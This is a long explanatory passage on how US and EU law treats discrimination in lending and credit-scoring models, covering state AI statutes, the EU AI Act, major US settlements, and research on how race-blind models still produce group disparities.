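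The applicant in the example was denied a loan because the credit bureau had put someone else's missed payment on her file, which raised her estimated risk to 14.2%. In Colorado, she could have the missed payment corrected and ask a person with authority to override the model to reconsider. She could not demand a correction of the 14.2% estimate, because the right to correction doesn't cover predictions and scores. If her file were accurate and the model overestimated risk for people like her, that right would not help her, and she would have to rely on the reviewer to notice the error.

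The reviewer must be trained, must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply defer to the model. But the lender only has to offer review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) calls human review unworkable in consumer lending and bad for fair lending. The fair-lending criticism has some merit, since loan officers' discretion is a classic source of disparate treatment. The blog also notes that the law is unclear on whether an applicant who gets less than the best price has suffered an "adverse outcome".

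Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The law doesn't ban unequal outcomes, so whether an unintended disparity is illegal in Colorado depends on the state's older statutes. If a model leads to a violation of those statutes, a court divides the fault between its developer and the lender, and neither can pass its share to the other by contract. Goodwin expects this to push companies to do much of the testing that the legislature stopped requiring.

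Colorado's start date could still change. The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by January 1, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could still cause a delay. California's rules on automated decisions also start on January 1. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes them as narrower than Colorado's because they apply only where the system substantially replaces human judgment.

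### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. In July 2026, the administration followed it with a proposal that specifically mentions Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat released a draft bill in June that would suspend some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

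New Jersey's rules and Chapter 93A would probably survive the draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the bill as covering state laws "targeting the development of AI models", whereas these laws apply to whatever a lender does, with or without AI. An executive order can't repeal a state statute either.

If a duty to prevent unintended disparities violates equal protection, as the Justice Department argues, New Jersey's rules are vulnerable too. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on the FHA suggests that this argument will be hard to win. Colorado has also repealed the challenged provision, so the xAI case may never produce a ruling on the argument.

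### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU directives are laws that each member state has to write into its own legislation. A directive from 2000 bans discrimination by race or ethnic origin in publicly available goods and services, including loans, and one from 2004 does the same for sex.

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, which is similar to disparate treatment in US law, means treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". This is similar to disparate impact, except that the lender must address less harmful alternatives as part of its own justification. Once a complainant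 has established facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to disprove it.

The EU's top court has read these provisions broadly. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in a Bulgarian town had hung the meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven meters up to prevent tampering, while those elsewhere were at eye level. The court held that a shopkeeper in the district could sue even though she was not Roma. It also held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnicity, and that otherwise it could be indirect discrimination. A lender that lowers the credit scores of everyone in a postcode is in a similar position.

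The EU has no general directive against discrimination by age, disability, religion or sexual orientation outside the workplace, because a 2008 proposal for one never became law. National laws fill many of these gaps, as Finland's did in the best-known European case about credit scoring.

### The Svea Ekonomi decision

In 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no record of payment defaults, and the company hadn't looked at his income. It had scored him on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, based on how often people with those traits failed to pay.

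Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers, who make up about 5% of Finland's population. The applicant would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in March 2018 that a company had directly discriminated against a man on multiple grounds by using the payment records of people who resembled him instead of assessing his own finances. The tribunal ordered the company to stop and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if it continued.

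The reasoning in the Svea Ekonomi decision can't apply to every statistical model, because all of them, including scores based on missed payments, judge applicants by how other people repaid. The company's system was unlawful because it scored protected characteristics directly and ignored the applicant's own financial situation. US law would lead to much the same result for sex, but not always for age. The decision gives little guidance on models that leave these traits out but produce the same gap between groups through other variables, which is the more common problem today.

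### The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Article 6 forbids lenders to discriminate against people legally resident in the EU on the basis of nationality, place of residence or any ground listed in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list includes sex, race, language, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, so the directive closes many of the gaps in the older ones. Member states had to apply it from November 20, 2026.

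Article 21 also lists "property", but a lender has to consider what an applicant owns, so Article 6 allows different conditions where objective criteria justify them. National courts must decide how much statistical evidence this justification requires, and they have had almost no time to consider the question.

The directive also bars lenders from using certain sensitive data to assess creditworthiness, including data on ethnic origin, religion and health.

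### What the AI Act demands of credit scoring

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. This category does not include models that score companies. A lender that builds its own model is a "provider" and has heavier duties than a lender that buys one, which is a "deployer".

The simplest models may not count as AI under the act. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that can fall outside the definition. But the passage is about mathematical optimization and is hard to apply to a credit scorecard, so a lender that relied on it to skip the act's requirements would take a considerable risk.

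Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The act sets no maximum gap between groups, so the provider has to choose a threshold and justify it.

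Article 10 requires the provider to document where its data came from and how it prepared them, check them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and correct any it finds. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

Credit data fail this standard in a predictable way. Group B made up 20% of the invented lender's applicants but only 15% of the people it approved. The lender's next model will train only on approved loans, so B will be underrepresented, and the data will include only the B borrowers the old model rated as good risks. Article 10 requires the provider to identify such gaps and work out how to address them.

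To check for ethnic bias, a provider needs to know or estimate people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally forbids it to process. Article 10 of the AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, if other data isn't enough and the provider deletes the sensitive data afterward. A lender may therefore use ethnicity to test a consumer-credit model but not to score applicants.

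Lenders must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Other articles cover robustness and a right to an explanation. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, with the technical standards running late, the Commission proposed to postpone the duties until the standards were ready, and to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Goodwin notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 on a delay. The agreement has no legal force until the EU publishes the amending regulation, which will set the exact date, in its Official Journal. On the Commission's timetable, the AI Act's duties would start about a year after those in the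 Consumer Credit Directive.

The act's high-risk rules will apply to a system already in use when they take effect only if its design changes significantly afterward. Lenders regularly refit their models, estimating new weights from newer data, and it is unclear whether this would count as a significant change.

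## What penalties have lenders paid for discrimination?

US lenders have been paying over discrimination for decades, including about $740 million in eight prominent settlements since 2011. Nearly all of that money came from cases about decisions by people such as loan officers, mortgage brokers and car dealers. Only $2.5 million came from a case about a lender's credit-risk models, and that case was also partly about human decisions. The EU can't yet fine lenders for breaking the AI Act's rules on credit scoring.

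### What the two statutes allow

An applicant who wins under ECOA can recover all her actual losses, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 and her legal costs. In a class action, total punitive damages can't exceed the smaller of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth. The invented lender refused 1,160 applicants from group B. If all of them won a class action and the lender was worth $20 million, they would share at most $200,000 in punitive damages, or about $172 each. Actual losses are easy to calculate for someone who paid too much interest, but much harder for someone who never got the loan.

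The FHA has had no such cap since 1988, when Congress abolished its $1,000 limit. A mortgage applicant can sue under both statutes but can't collect twice for the same loan.

The largest sums come from government cases. The Justice Department can sue under either statute over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, meaning that it was a regular part of the lender's business, and can seek compensation for everyone affected. The FHA also allows civil penalties, which go to the government, of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones. Inflation adjustments have since more than doubled both limits, but they are still trivial for a large bank. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows the CFPB to seek larger penalties, up to $1 million a day before inflation adjustment, for knowing violations.

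| Lender and date | Amount | Practice alleged | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countrywide, December 2011 | $335 million in compensation | Discretion over mortgage prices; steering into subprime loans | Paid; case closed in 2016 |
| Wells Fargo, July 2012 | $184.3 million in compensation, $50 million in down-payment aid | Same as Countrywide | Claims closed in 2013 |
| Ally, December 2013 | $80 million in damages, $18 million penalty | Dealers' mark-ups on car loans | Paid |
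| Lakeland Bank, September 2022 | About $13 million in loan subsidies and outreach | Avoiding Black and Hispanic neighborhoods | Runs to September 2027; court refused to end it early |
| City National Bank, January 2023 | $31 million, mostly loan subsidies | Avoiding Black and Hispanic neighborhoods | Listed as ongoing |
| Citibank, November 2023 | $24.5 million penalty, $1.4 million in compensation | Refusing credit cards to people of Armenian origin | CFPB ended it early |
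| Townstone Financial, November 2024 | $105,000 penalty | Discouraging Black mortgage applicants | Court refused to cancel it |
| Earnest, July 2025 | $2.5 million | Model inputs, automatic refusals, manual overrides, lack of testing | In force |

All eight lenders settled, so no court decided whether they had discriminated. Penalties in the strict sense make up only about $43 million of the total. Most of the rest is compensation for past borrowers or subsidies for future ones.

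### Discretion over mortgage prices

Countrywide, once one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, set each borrower's price from credit-related factors but let its loan officers and brokers change the interest rate and fees. The Justice Department alleged that, as a result, more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more than white borrowers between 2004 and 2008 for reasons unrelated to credit risk. According to the complaint, Countrywide knew about the price gaps and set no meaningful limits on these changes. The department also alleged that Countrywide steered thousands of people who qualified for prime loans into subprime ones, which cost more and carry a higher risk of foreclosure. Countrywide's settlement averaged no more than about $1,700 per borrower.

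The allegations against Wells Fargo were almost the same. They covered customers of independent brokers, including about 30,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers who had paid too much and about 4,000 whom the bank had steered into subprime loans. The Justice Department's *Cleveland one of eight areas to get money in Wells Fargo settlement* (2012) put the compensation at $125 million. Another $50 million in down-payment aid brought the total to the $175 million reported in headlines at the time. The Justice Department has since updated the compensation to $184.3 million.

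In both cases the government used the lender's own formula as the benchmark. It objected to what employees and brokers added to the calculated price and did not claim that the calculated price itself was unfair. If Countrywide's formula had overstated the risk of Black borrowers, this approach would have missed the resulting overcharge.

The CFPB found that Citibank employees had singled out credit card applicants with Armenian-sounding surnames, especially around Glendale, California, and treated them as likely to commit fraud. Using surnames as a proxy for national origin is disparate treatment, and it would still violate Regulation B.

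### Ally's dealer mark-ups

Most people who finance a car through a dealer never deal with the lender that ends up with the loan. Ally assessed the buyer's credit and quoted the dealer a "buy rate". The dealer could charge the customer a higher rate, and CFPB investigators found that Ally shared some or all of the extra revenue with the dealer. If the buy rate on a $20,000, five-year loan is 6% and the dealer charges 7.5%, the customer pays about $850 more over the life of the loan, although her credit risk hasn't changed.

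The CFPB and the Justice Department concluded that Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher mark-ups than similar white borrowers. According to the consent order, whose findings Ally did not admit, the gap was 0.29 percentage points for Black borrowers, 0.20 for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. By its estimate, Black borrowers paid over $300 extra per loan and the others over $200, on about 235,000 loans.

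The agencies estimated these borrowers' race from surnames and addresses, because Regulation B generally forbids dealers to ask. The House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015) attacked the method, citing internal CFPB documents. In a test on people whose race was known, the method identified only about 19 of every 100 Black applicants as Black. American Banker's *House GOP accuses CFPB of improper auto lending crackdown* cites the newspaper's earlier finding that CFPB staff knew they were overestimating the number of minority borrowers harmed. Both criticisms can be true, because a method that labels people Black only when the probability is very high will miss most Black people, while adding up everyone's probabilities can still give too high a total.

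A second report, the House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), covers how the CFPB decided whom to pay. The agency had already announced that Ally had harmed 235,000 people. Its staff warned internally that if borrowers had to confirm their race before getting a check, as the Justice Department wanted, only 36,000 to 143,000 might be paid. The agencies ended up with two groups:

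- 201,212 people with at least a 95% estimated probability of belonging to a minority would get a check unless they opted out. Only 0.46% did.
- 218,457 people with a probability between 50% and 95% had to return a form stating that they were eligible. About 48% did, and nobody checked their answers.

This produced 235,319 eligible accounts, almost exactly the announced number. A CFPB official told the committee's staff that the result had validated the method. The result is weak evidence for that, because CFPB staff designed the process with the target in mind and few people refuse a payment. But the high cutoff for automatic payment limited the errors. If the estimates were accurate, no more than about 10,000 of the 201,212 people above the cutoff were white.

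The Republican staff's stronger objection was to how the CFPB identified overcharged borrowers. The agency counted any minority borrower whose mark-up was above the white average, although many white borrowers also paid more than that average. The staff argued that the agency should have compared people with similar credit who borrowed similar amounts from the same dealer at about the same time.

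The size of the measured gap depends on which loans are compared. If every dealer treats all its customers alike, but minority buyers tend to go to dealers with high mark-ups, a comparison within each dealership would show no gap, while a comparison across all of Ally's loans would show a large one. Whether Ally is responsible for the larger gap depends on whether ECOA covers disparate impact. An internal CFPB memo from October 2013 called the evidence "strictly statistical", so the case relied heavily on disparate impact.

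A 2014 CFPB memo also acknowledged a problem with the doctrine itself. In a 2011 case against Walmart, the Supreme Court had held that leaving pay and promotion to local managers was the opposite of a uniform employment practice, and the memo conceded that car dealers' discretion would be hard to distinguish from this. When the agency later settled with the car lender American Honda Finance and with Fifth Third Bank, it announced only that "thousands" of minority borrowers had paid too much.

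According to the CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages*, the settlement administrator mailed borrowers the whole fund with interest. In 2018 Congress and President Trump canceled the agency's guidance on car loans, but borrowers kept the money, and ECOA and Regulation B did not change. The CFPB's page on the case, *Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank*, now opens with a notice about the 2026 rule change. The CFPB would need proof of intent to bring the same case today, but the Justice Department could still bring a mortgage case like Countrywide under the FHA.

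### Neighborhoods that lenders avoided

Redlining means avoiding a neighborhood because of the race or national origin of the people who live there. The name comes from federal housing maps of the 1930s, which marked many Black neighborhoods in red.

The Justice Department (2023) alleged that City National Bank avoided mortgage lending in majority-Black and Hispanic parts of Los Angeles from 2017 through at least 2020. Only one of the 11 branches the bank had opened or acquired in 20 years was in such a neighborhood, according to LAist. The department said the bank's mortgage lending there was also well behind that of comparable banks. City National disagreed with the allegations but agreed to spend at least $29.5 million subsidizing loans in those neighborhoods, as part of what was then the department's largest redlining settlement. The allegations against Lakeland were similar and covered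 the Newark area from 2015 to 2021.

These settlements mostly pay for new lending because most of the people harmed never applied and the bank has no record of them. Testing a credit-risk model would not have uncovered the problem, because a bank could approve Black and white applicants at identical rates while receiving almost no applications from Black neighborhoods.

Townstone, a small Chicago mortgage company, was accused of discouraging applicants through what its staff said on a radio show and podcast about Black neighborhoods. (Regulation B's narrower ban on discouragement can still cover statements like that.)

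### Earnest: a lender's models under scrutiny

Earnest makes and refinances student loans, and it made personal loans until 2020. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, an applicant first had to pass fixed "knockout" rules and early screening models, then received a score that determined approval and the interest rate. The state's allegations covered almost every part of this process.

Until September 2017, the score for refinancing included the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. Two graduates with the same income and debts could get different interest rates because of where they had studied. The state alleged that the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, but the settlement includes no figures for the gap.

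Until June 2023, Earnest used a knockout rule that automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before it considered whether they could repay. The state alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin.

Earnest's staff could also overrule the models. Written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions, but until 2018 individual underwriters changed decisions and prices on their own. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions on how to weigh them. An underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the model's score called for a higher rate. Nobody had to record the reasons, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. In internal chats, employees discussed individual underwriters' biases.

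The state alleged that some of this judgment then entered a model. Earnest had designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model predicts what the lender would have done rather than who will default. The company allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. It also required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending policy, but the officer never received a certificate.

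Earnest denied the allegations, but to avoid litigation it paid $2.5 million to the state and accepted these duties:

- It must test its models and knockout rules for fair-lending problems every year. Events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee require additional tests.
- It must keep an inventory of its models, with the algorithms, training data, parameters and test results for each. It must also keep records of individual decisions for four years.
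- An internal team with a named chair must oversee the algorithms, and employees must be able to report concerns about bias without repercussions.
- It can't use the cohort default rate or a school's rank in any model, refuse applicants automatically for lacking a green card, or ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.
- It must use interpretable models for lending decisions and be able to check the reasons it gives refused applicants, because the state also alleged that staff had picked inaccurate reasons from an incomplete drop-down menu.

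Earnest had to review its compliance within 180 days, correct any problems and report to the state. It must then file annual reports for three years, until about 2029. Earnest must still do the testing despite the CFPB's new rule, because its agreement with Massachusetts requires it. The agreement does not specify how to measure a disparity or how large a gap is acceptable, so Earnest has to decide both itself, at least until the state objects.

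### How much of this money concerned models?

Cases about discretion over prices account for about $667 million of the $740 million, or 90%. Redlining and discouragement make up 6%, the Citibank case 3.5%, and the Earnest case about a third of 1%. Even the Earnest payment covers manual overrides and inaccurate notices as well as models, and the disputed variable was in a simple scorecard with weights set by hand.

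These cases are therefore evidence that letting people adjust a model's price is risky, which is a reason for a lender to automate. They provide little evidence on whether credit-risk models discriminate, so they don't show that the automated price is fair. No regulator has imposed a large penalty that would settle what counts as an unfair model. This may be because models cause less unlawful discrimination than people do, or because their disparities are harder to find and easier to justify.

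The best-known investigation of an automated system ended without a penalty. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps. The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department found no unlawful discrimination, either intentional or through disparate impact. Men and women with similar credit characteristics had similar results, and differences in the applicants' credit explained the cases in the complaints. The department criticized poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

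Many of the couples had assumed that sharing their finances meant sharing a credit record, but a wife who uses her husband's card as an authorized user does not build the same record as he does. The applicant in the invented example had the same problem because all her borrowing had been in her husband's name. Comparing men and women with similar credit files is a good way to check whether the lender treats them differently, but it can't detect a disadvantage that is already in the files. The finding therefore clears Goldman Sachs of a legal violation without showing that the Apple Card's outcomes were equal.

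### Attempts since 2025 to end earlier settlements

The Trump administration has asked courts to release several lenders from settlements reached under President Joe Biden. News From The States traces the effort to Trump's order against disparate-impact liability, which told agencies to reconsider existing settlements. The order is an odd basis for ending redlining settlements, because redlining is disparate treatment. In court, the Justice Department mostly argued that the banks had already done what they promised.

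Courts at first granted the government's requests to end consent orders early. Trustmark National Bank's 2021 order was due to run until at least October 2026, but a court ended it in the spring of 2025 after nobody opposed the request, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trustmark redlining consent order terminated* (2025). Courts also ended orders against Evolve, Ameris and Patriot banks. Nonprofit groups then began filing briefs against the requests. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court denies early termination of Lakeland Bank redlining consent order* (2026) lists three cases in which such groups opposed the government, and the courts refused its request in all three.

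Under new leadership, the CFPB asked the court in the Townstone case to undo a settlement the agency had negotiated a few months earlier, calling the original lawsuit an attack on the company's speech. The judge refused in June 2025, citing the importance of keeping judgments final.

A month later, a federal judge in Pennsylvania kept the order against ESSA Bank & Trust in force. *Judge rejects DOJ's bid to end bank's redlining settlement*, in National Mortgage News, reports that ESSA had paid out its loan subsidies but was $173,000 short on advertising and community outreach. Its lawyer could not say whether the bank would continue those activities without the order. The government did not appeal.

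On July 31, 2026, Judge Claire Cecchi refused to end Lakeland's redlining consent order early. The Justice Department had argued that the bank had substantially complied and was committed to finishing the rest, but Cecchi replied that "a promise to reach substantial compliance in the future is not substantial compliance", according to Banking Dive. The bank still had to distribute about $4.2 million of its $12 million loan fund, spend $150,000 a year on outreach and education, and keep two Newark-area branches open. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *District court denies early termination of redlining consent order* (2026), the bank also offered no concrete evidence that ending the order early would serve the public interest. The department can ask again, but the order expires in September 2027.

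The nonprofits could influence these cases because a judge had to approve the change. Citibank's settlement was a CFPB order, so the agency could end it without going to court. When it did, the bank had already paid the penalty and compensated applicants, according to Orrick's *CFPB terminates 2023 consent order against national bank*. The five-year order would otherwise have run until November 2028.

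## How can a model that never sees race or sex disadvantage a group?

A model that uses no protected characteristic as an input, usually called a blind model, can still produce very different results for different groups. As the Apple Card complaints illustrated, leaving sex out of a formula does not help a wife whose credit file is weaker than her husband's. These differences can arise in several ways, and a remedy for one often does not fix another.

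In mortgage lending, these effects now seem to matter more than prejudiced loan officers. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential application data that included the recommendations of race-blind automated underwriting systems. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the value of the home, and the automated systems approved them less often. Recorded risk factors explained most of the gap in refusal rates, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points, and risk factors missing from the data probably explained part of the remainder.

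### Proxies, and models that simply predict better

Suppose two ZIP codes have 1,000 applicants each. In the first, 800 belong to group B and 200 to group A, and in the second the numbers are reversed. Members of B default 14% of the time and members of A 4%, because B has less savings, which the lender doesn't record. Where people live doesn't itself affect whether they default. A model without ZIP codes gives everyone a 9% risk, so a lender with a 10% cutoff approves them all. A model with ZIP codes estimates 12% for the first area and 6% for the second, so the lender refuses 80% of B and 20% of A. Its mistakes include refusing those 200 members of A, whose risk is only 4%. If the lender recorded savings, ZIP code would add nothing to the prediction and the model would give it no weight.

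A more flexible model can widen a gap without any such stand-in. Suppose an old model gives all 300 applicants with low incomes an 8% risk. A newer one correctly estimates that those with steady pay default 4% of the time and those with irregular pay 12%. Of the 200 applicants in A, 80 have irregular pay, compared with 70 of the 100 in B. The old model approved everyone, while the new one approves only applicants with steady pay, who make up 60% of A and 30% of B.

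Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, tried to measure which of these two effects is larger. They predicted default on US mortgages with traditional models and with machine learning, then simulated the interest rates that competing lenders would set with each. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning, which also widened the differences in interest rates both between and within groups. Most of the change came from the models' greater flexibility, and less came from their ability to infer a borrower's race. So a lender that removes every suspected proxy for race may still see the rate gaps between groups grow when it adopts machine learning.

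### One formula for two groups

The same entry in a credit file can mean different things for different people. Suppose men with less than three years of credit history default 9% of the time, while women with equally short histories default 5% of the time because many of them have managed money for years under a husband's name. If three-quarters of the short-history borrowers are men, a model that doesn't see sex predicts the average, 8%, for all of them. By the invented lender's break-even formula, everyone with a short history pays 8.7% interest. With accurate estimates, the women would pay 6.8% and the men 9.3%.

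The best evidence that this happens with real scores comes from *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), which linked credit-bureau records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a VantageScore of 650, a middling result on a common US credit score, 61% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next four years, compared with 47% of white and 39% of Asian borrowers. The score also understated the risk of people from poor families. An earlier analysis by the company behind VantageScore found no racial bias, but it estimated race from ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues got the same result when they used that method, so the ZIP-code estimates had masked most of the difference.

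At a given score, then, the system understates the risk of Black borrowers. Yet Bakker and colleagues also found that among people with the same later repayment record, Black people had started with lower scores. Both can be true. Suppose 20 of 100 people in group A will default, and 40 of 100 in group B. A score rates 64 of A's 80 repayers and 8 of its 20 defaulters as "good". In B, it rates 42 of the 60 repayers and 14 of the 40 defaulters as good. Among people rated good, 11% of A (8 of 72) and 25% of B (14 of 56) default, so the score understates B's risk. But it rates 80% of A's repayers as good and only 70% of B's, so a reliable applicant from B is less likely to get a good rating than one from A.

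### Thin and noisy files

A model can also predict a group's average risk correctly but have too little information to tell its members apart. Suppose 100 applicants have almost nothing on file. Eighty have a true risk of 5% and twenty have a risk of 35%, but the model gives all of them the average, 11%. That is above the lender's cutoff, so the lender refuses everyone, including the 80 it would have approved if their files had been fuller. With 90 safe applicants and 10 risky ones, the average would be 8%, below the cutoff, and the lender would approve all 100. Poor information therefore harms groups whose average risk is above the cutoff.

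In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how much less accurate credit scores are for some groups. They combined TransUnion credit files for 50 million people with property records and with marketing data from which they inferred race. Among mortgage applicants, the score's AUC was 7% lower for minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

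The accuracy gap between groups could have come from the formula or the data. To test the formula, Blattner and Nelson built models from data on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 variables from their credit files. They fitted separate models for each group, then reweighted the data so that small groups counted as much as large ones. Neither change had much effect on the gap, whether they used logistic regression or machine learning. The machine-learning models were better at predicting who belonged to a minority, but that didn't narrow the gap either.

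The data mattered much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on file, and scores are less accurate for people who have one. Differences like these accounted for roughly half of the gap. The other half was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding payday-loan records, which the main credit bureaus usually lack, did not help. One possibility is that minority and poorer borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to foresee.

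Laura Blattner told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that a single default several years ago may reveal little about the future. It can still sharply lower the score of a borrower with little credit history, because there is little other information to offset it.

Blattner and Nelson then estimated the effect of this noise. In their model of a mortgage lender, the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. When they simulated equally precise scores for both groups, the gap in approval rates shrank by about half. Nearly half of the extra minority approvals came from loans that the lender had been wrong to refuse. The simulation does not show how to make the scores equally precise, but it suggests that better data would achieve more than a better algorithm.

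Estimates of how thin credit files are depend on who is counted. Bakker and colleagues found that Black Americans had about 10 accounts on file by age 30 and white Americans about 11. The groups differed mainly in late payments, most often on phone, television and utility bills, followed by medical bills. Income and wealth explained at most about a third of the difference in late payments, so adding income to a lender's model would probably not remove that difference.

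### Lenders learn only from the people they approve

The invented lender rejected applicants with less than three years of credit history, including 500 who had paid their rent on time for two years. Suppose only 4% of those 500 would have defaulted. The lender can't discover this because it has no repayment record for any of them. Its next model will train on its past loans, which contain no evidence against the old rule. This mainly harms group B, which the rule excludes more often.

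Missing data can also make a group look less risky than it is. Suppose loan officers approved 100 applicants with short credit histories as exceptions because they knew the families had money, and 3 of the applicants defaulted. A model trained on those loans without data on family money would estimate a 3% default risk for applicants with short histories and approve the next thousand, most of whom have no such backing.

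The same problem affects research, because a score's accuracy among approved borrowers may not match its accuracy among everyone who applied. Blattner and Nelson got around this by checking who fell 90 days behind on other debts, since more than 90% of the mortgage applicants in their data, including refused ones, had some other loan or card. They also looked at the extra borrowers whom banks approve just before a Community Reinvestment Act examination, when they lend a little more freely. The banks would otherwise have refused these borrowers, so their defaults give an idea of the risk near the cutoff.

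A refusal also affects the applicant's next application. Someone who doesn't get a loan has no repayments to add to their credit file, so the next lender sees the same thin file.

### Charging more to people who don't shop around

Besides measuring risk, the lender can set prices by what each borrower will accept. Suppose everyone in both groups has a 5% risk, so that the break-even rate is 6.8%. The lender's model predicts which applicants won't compare offers and adds a percentage point to their rates. If it flags half of B and a fifth of A, B pays 7.3% on average and A pays 7.0% for the same risk. The model can do this without information about race, using only signs of how people shop.

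Such a margin is hard to separate from a charge for risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) does so using the fees charged by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many US mortgages. The companies take over the risk of default from the lender in return for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The lender has little reason to charge two borrowers with the same fee different rates for risk, so a racial gap in rates between such borrowers must come from something else.

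The 2019 paper estimated the gap for Black and Hispanic borrowers at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on loans to buy a home and 3.6 on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is about $237 a year. The gap for Black borrowers in the Ally case was 29 basis points. The 2019 paper estimated that the mortgage gaps cost Black and Hispanic borrowers a total of $765 million a year. The published version (Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to over $450 million, using a sample that also covers loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

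Online lenders did not eliminate the gap. On loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, their disparities were about as large as other lenders', but they were smaller on some government-insured loans. As a possible explanation, Bartlett and colleagues suggested in 2019 that algorithms might charge more where competition is weak or identify borrowers who shop around little, but they did not observe this directly. Borrowers can also pay an upfront fee for a lower rate, so the gap in total cost may differ from the gap in interest rates.

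### An audit of 79,251 automated loans

Outsiders rarely see all the data that a lender's model uses, but Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) did for *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. A large US fintech platform that approves and prices unsecured personal loans without human involvement gave them the full set of risk variables and the monthly repayments for 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019.

Comparing default rates between groups can be a misleading test of whether a lender holds them to the same standard. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk of default perfectly and approves anyone below 10%. The approved borrowers in group A mostly have risks near 3%, and those in group B near 7%. B then defaults more than twice as often, and someone comparing default rates would conclude that the lender had been easier on B, even though it held both groups to the same limit. The average default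 rate of everyone below a cutoff is a poor guide to where the cutoff is. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

Comparing returns avoids most of this problem, because the interest rate is supposed to make up for the risk. At the invented lender's break-even prices, borrowers with a 3% risk pay 5.7% and those with a 7% risk pay 8.1%, and the lender earns 4% on both. If the lender believes a group's risk is 7% when it is really 5%, it charges the group 8.1% and earns 5.2%. An unusually high return on a group's loans therefore suggests that the group paid too much for its risk, and an unusually low return suggests that it paid too little. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of test in the 1950s.

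Coots and colleagues pooled each group's repayments and calculated the internal rate of return, the yearly rate the lender earned after losses.

| Group | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Lender's yearly return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
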